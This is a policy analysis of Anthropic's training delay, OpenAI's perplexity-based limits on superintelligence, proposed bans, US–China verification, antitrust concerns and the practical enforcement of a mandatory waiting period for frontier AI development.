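Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve the model's alignment. Amodei said that the delay was not prompted by a security incident or a credible concern about one. The delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic is dissatisfied with its progress. The company has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

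Anthropic describes specific uses for the time. Diario TI reports that the company moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and plans to move more than 100 others. The company also found and fixed over 18,000 internal security problems and built tightly restricted computing clusters to make model weights harder to steal. Amodei presents all of these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

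He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Both can be right, because Anthropic's next product may lose six weeks to a rival's while its researchers keep improving methods and the rest of the industry keeps training. The public benefits mainly from the security work, and Anthropic could have done some of that without a delay.

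The delay is another exception to the earlier payoff table, since Anthropic held back alone. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, though a share price can move for many reasons. Google did not follow Anthropic's example and released four new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

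### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

Hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, describe human control as "the reason to place limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes their two principles: the limits would rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved, and moving past "successive capability thresholds should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place".

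OpenAI argues that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if they could not understand it. Altman wrote that society would soon have to decide how much smarter than people it was comfortable letting AI become. He admitted that this position did not come naturally to him and that the details would matter a lot.

OpenAI wants to set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely continuations. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed the measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November, when he published some of the company's results. He considers progress in prediction the key to understanding progress in AI.

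Pachocki wants developers to agree on a perplexity score that none will go below until their ability to monitor AI reaches a stated milestone. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, so a lower score is better. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's perplexity was about 2.7. OpenAI says that transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity appeared below 0.8. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.7, or a perplexity of about 2, but does not know what they will be.

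Unlike the EU's compute threshold, perplexity measures what training achieved, so it could catch an efficient model that used little computing power. A company can also track it during training, before anyone gives the model tools. But Pachocki admits that perplexity misses gains from later techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that researchers at Google DeepMind say a low score does not prove accuracy, and that Microsoft's AI chief says different labs' scores are not directly comparable. An outside body could make scores mostly comparable by testing every model on the same secret text, but it would still need other tests to find out what damage a model could do to a power grid.

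The larger gap is enforcement. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI sets no initial limit and does not say who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. The proposal also gives governments no specific role. Amodei welcomes perplexity as a step towards a common measure but wants the law, rather than an agreement among laboratories, to bind everyone.

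### The case for a ban and the case against a pause

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a stronger measure, a ban on superintelligence. OpenAI would let its limit rise as safety improved, while a ban would hold until Congress repealed it. A ban would give each company less reason to race toward superintelligence, because none could hope to win. Voters can also understand a ban more easily than a score for predicting text.

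The ban's effect would depend on how Congress defined superintelligence. The definition would have to use something inspectors could measure before superintelligence existed, since a ban that took effect only afterwards might come too late. If Congress set the threshold far above current models, companies could approach it at full speed, and one might cross it between two tests. A threshold close to current models would in practice stop frontier development. A speed limit could therefore complement a ban by giving officials time to enforce it.

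Amodei rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that it could not do so safely.

Mowshowitz finds this unsatisfying. Only the point about authoritarian states depends on what rivals do, so he wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country and company. He also thinks Amodei does not explain why he believes AI can be safe, or how Anthropic would find out that it could not. In February, Anthropic dropped its general pledge to pause, so the promise to stop is weaker than it sounds.

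Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. He and Amodei disagree mostly about how long safety research will take. Amodei thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than America's lead over China. Nobody has strong evidence for either estimate. Domestic rules might provide enough time if Amodei is right, but only an international agreement could provide the years Lifland thinks are needed.

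### China and verification

A common objection to any American slowdown is that China would overtake the United States. Amodei writes that American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the automation of AI research by two months. That is between a sixth and a third of the lead. The delay to the later milestone, of up to five months, could use up most of a six-month lead. If the lead is closer to the four months that Epoch AI measured for the best open models' general ability, that delay could eliminate it.

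This arithmetic assumes that Chinese companies keep their present speed, but those that learn from American models, through distillation or published research, would slow down too. Amodei also wants to pair domestic rules with tighter controls on chips and on China's remote use of foreign data centres. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he wants stronger protection against model theft. Mowshowitz thinks such measures make the Chinese threat manageable. They seem enough to justify a wait of two or three months, but a pause of several years would depend on China's consent.

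Any agreement would need verification. According to Infobae, Amodei compares an international speed limit on self-improvement to the SALT treaties, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles, and considers such a limit only just possible. Each side could use satellites to count the other's missile launchers. Satellites can also find large data centres, but they cannot show whether engineers are using their newest model to design the next one. Inspectors would need access to a company's internal records, which the Chinese and US governments would both be reluctant to grant.

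An international cap on computing power would be easier to check, because chips and electricity use leave physical traces. This is a good reason to prefer Lifland's kind of limit in a treaty, even if a waiting period works better at home. In September, the White House took steps towards an incident hotline with China, which could help in an emergency but would not provide for inspections.

### Antitrust law

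American antitrust law forbids many agreements in which competitors restrict what they sell, because such agreements usually harm customers. A promise by the leading AI companies to delay better models could look like such an agreement, whatever the companies' motive. Amodei calls some forms of coordination "legally challenging", and Infobae reports that he wants the government to issue an antitrust waiver so that competitors can discuss coordination.

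OpenAI's proposal is more exposed to this problem than Amodei's proposed law, because its shared limits would require companies to negotiate when to hold back their products. If Congress imposed a waiting period, each company could obey it without agreeing on anything with its rivals.

Voluntary coordination is still defensible, but its terms should address this objection. A waiver could cover safety thresholds and test methods and exclude prices, customers and release dates. Officials could attend the meetings and publish what the companies agreed. The waiver should also expire, so that companies would have to show that the agreement had improved safety in order to renew it. Without these conditions, a few rich firms could use a safety pact to avoid competing.

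### Incumbents and regulators

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted in June that Amodei's call for mandatory testing would bring accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its own dominance. The accusation returned in November, when Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argued that rules for companies with large legal teams would let those companies write the rules and shut others out. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points to a related tension between executives' warnings about the race and their fundraising to compete in it.

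Anthropic's lobbying partly supports its critics' case. Amodei now says that a federal law should mainly set a minimum that states can exceed, and that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits. But Diario TI, citing TechCrunch, reports that an Anthropic draft bill from October would have overridden state laws. Charlie Bullock of LawAI says the company lobbies for minimal oversight, regardless of what Amodei writes.

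The waiting period would do little to entrench the leading company, because it applies to a company that has just advanced the frontier and leaves those behind free to catch up. A start-up that trained a weaker model could use it in research immediately. Capability thresholds are more likely to entrench the leader, because an agency could let existing models stay above a new threshold but stop rivals from crossing it.

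Le Pogam also objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never addresses how to align the officials who could switch it off. The order against Claude Fable 5 showed that officials can act in secret and on weak evidence. Amodei does ask for a well-defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland expects many problems with giving government this power but prefers that to letting companies weigh the risks of their own work.

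A fixed waiting period avoids part of this dispute because everyone can calculate when it ends. But if an agency can extend the period without limit, the end date again depends on the agency's discretion. Congress could set a maximum, such as 180 days, and require the agency to publish its reasons for any extension and allow appeals. The agency would lose some flexibility but keep its separate power to block a dangerous model.

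### The cost of delayed benefits

Opponents of a slowdown can fairly object that patients could die because cures were delayed. Amodei believes that AI could help cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

Whether a delay would save lives overall depends heavily on its length, as some rough, invented figures show. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose more advanced AI would prevent 1% of these deaths. A two-month delay would then result in 60 million × 0.01 × 2/12, or 100,000, additional deaths. With a world population of about 8.2 billion, the delay would prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about one in 82,000. A 50-year ban would result in 30 million additional deaths and would have to reduce that chance by more than one in about 270.

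These figures don't account for future generations, economic gains or the difficulty of estimating the chance of extinction. They still show that lost benefits are a much better argument against a long ban than against a short delay. The losses from a ban could also be smaller than the example implies if systems below the limit proved good enough for most medical research.

The waiting period would have even smaller drawbacks, because it restricts only research on more capable AI. A hospital or a drug company could use the new model on its first day of sale. Patients would still lose some benefit because the next model would arrive later. A compute cap on AI research would have similar drawbacks, while a pause on all frontier training would delay better models of every kind, including medical ones.

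### Enforcing a wait

Congress would probably have to pass a new law to slow or ban development. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog argues that no existing statute mentions frontier training runs or capability limits, and that the emergency powers most likely to apply have never been used to set the pace of a technology. The Supreme Court has refused to let a president base peacetime tariffs on one of those powers. Amodei argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move very slowly, so he wants companies to set voluntary standards while Congress works on a law.

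Inspectors would first need to know when the wait begins. Developers often improve a model in small steps, and a company could claim that no single step made it "significantly" better, even though ten improvements of 3% each compound to about 34%. A law could prevent this by comparing each version with the last model that completed a wait, and requiring a new wait whenever the total gain passes a set amount. A company should also have to declare a model finished once its staff begin using it for ordinary work.

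The company would then have to block the new model from the systems where its staff do capability research. Its records should show which model did each task, and embedded evaluators could compare those records with spending on AI agents and with researchers' code. A whistleblower might notice activity missing from the records. Evaluators would have to find a breach quickly, because a fine imposed a year later might be less than the company's lead was worth.

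The safety exemption would cause the most arguments, because researchers could describe much of their work as safety research, and a better way to find flaws in a model's reasoning can also make the model more capable. One answer is to have an embedded evaluator approve each exempt project, and to keep the project's results from the team training the next model until the wait ends. If evaluators approved too few projects, the rule would slow the safety research that the wait is supposed to make time for.

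The restriction also has to cover customers. If Anthropic released a new model during its waiting period, OpenAI could subscribe and use it to improve a competing one. The developer could forbid this in its contracts and watch for heavy use by other frontier companies. It could do neither with an open-weight model, so it would have to hold back the weights until the wait was over, though foreign companies could still publish theirs.

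The rule would not affect most start-ups and universities, because they do not train models that advance the frontier. A university group could fine-tune an old model, publish a new training method or study a new model's safety without waiting. A careless definition could still cover some of them. Academics who used a newly released model to develop a better training method, or a start-up that sold research software to Google, would in a sense be helping to make future frontier models more capable. Congress could avoid this by applying the ban on use only to frontier developers and the contractors who work on their models, and exempting published academic research below a stated level of computing power.
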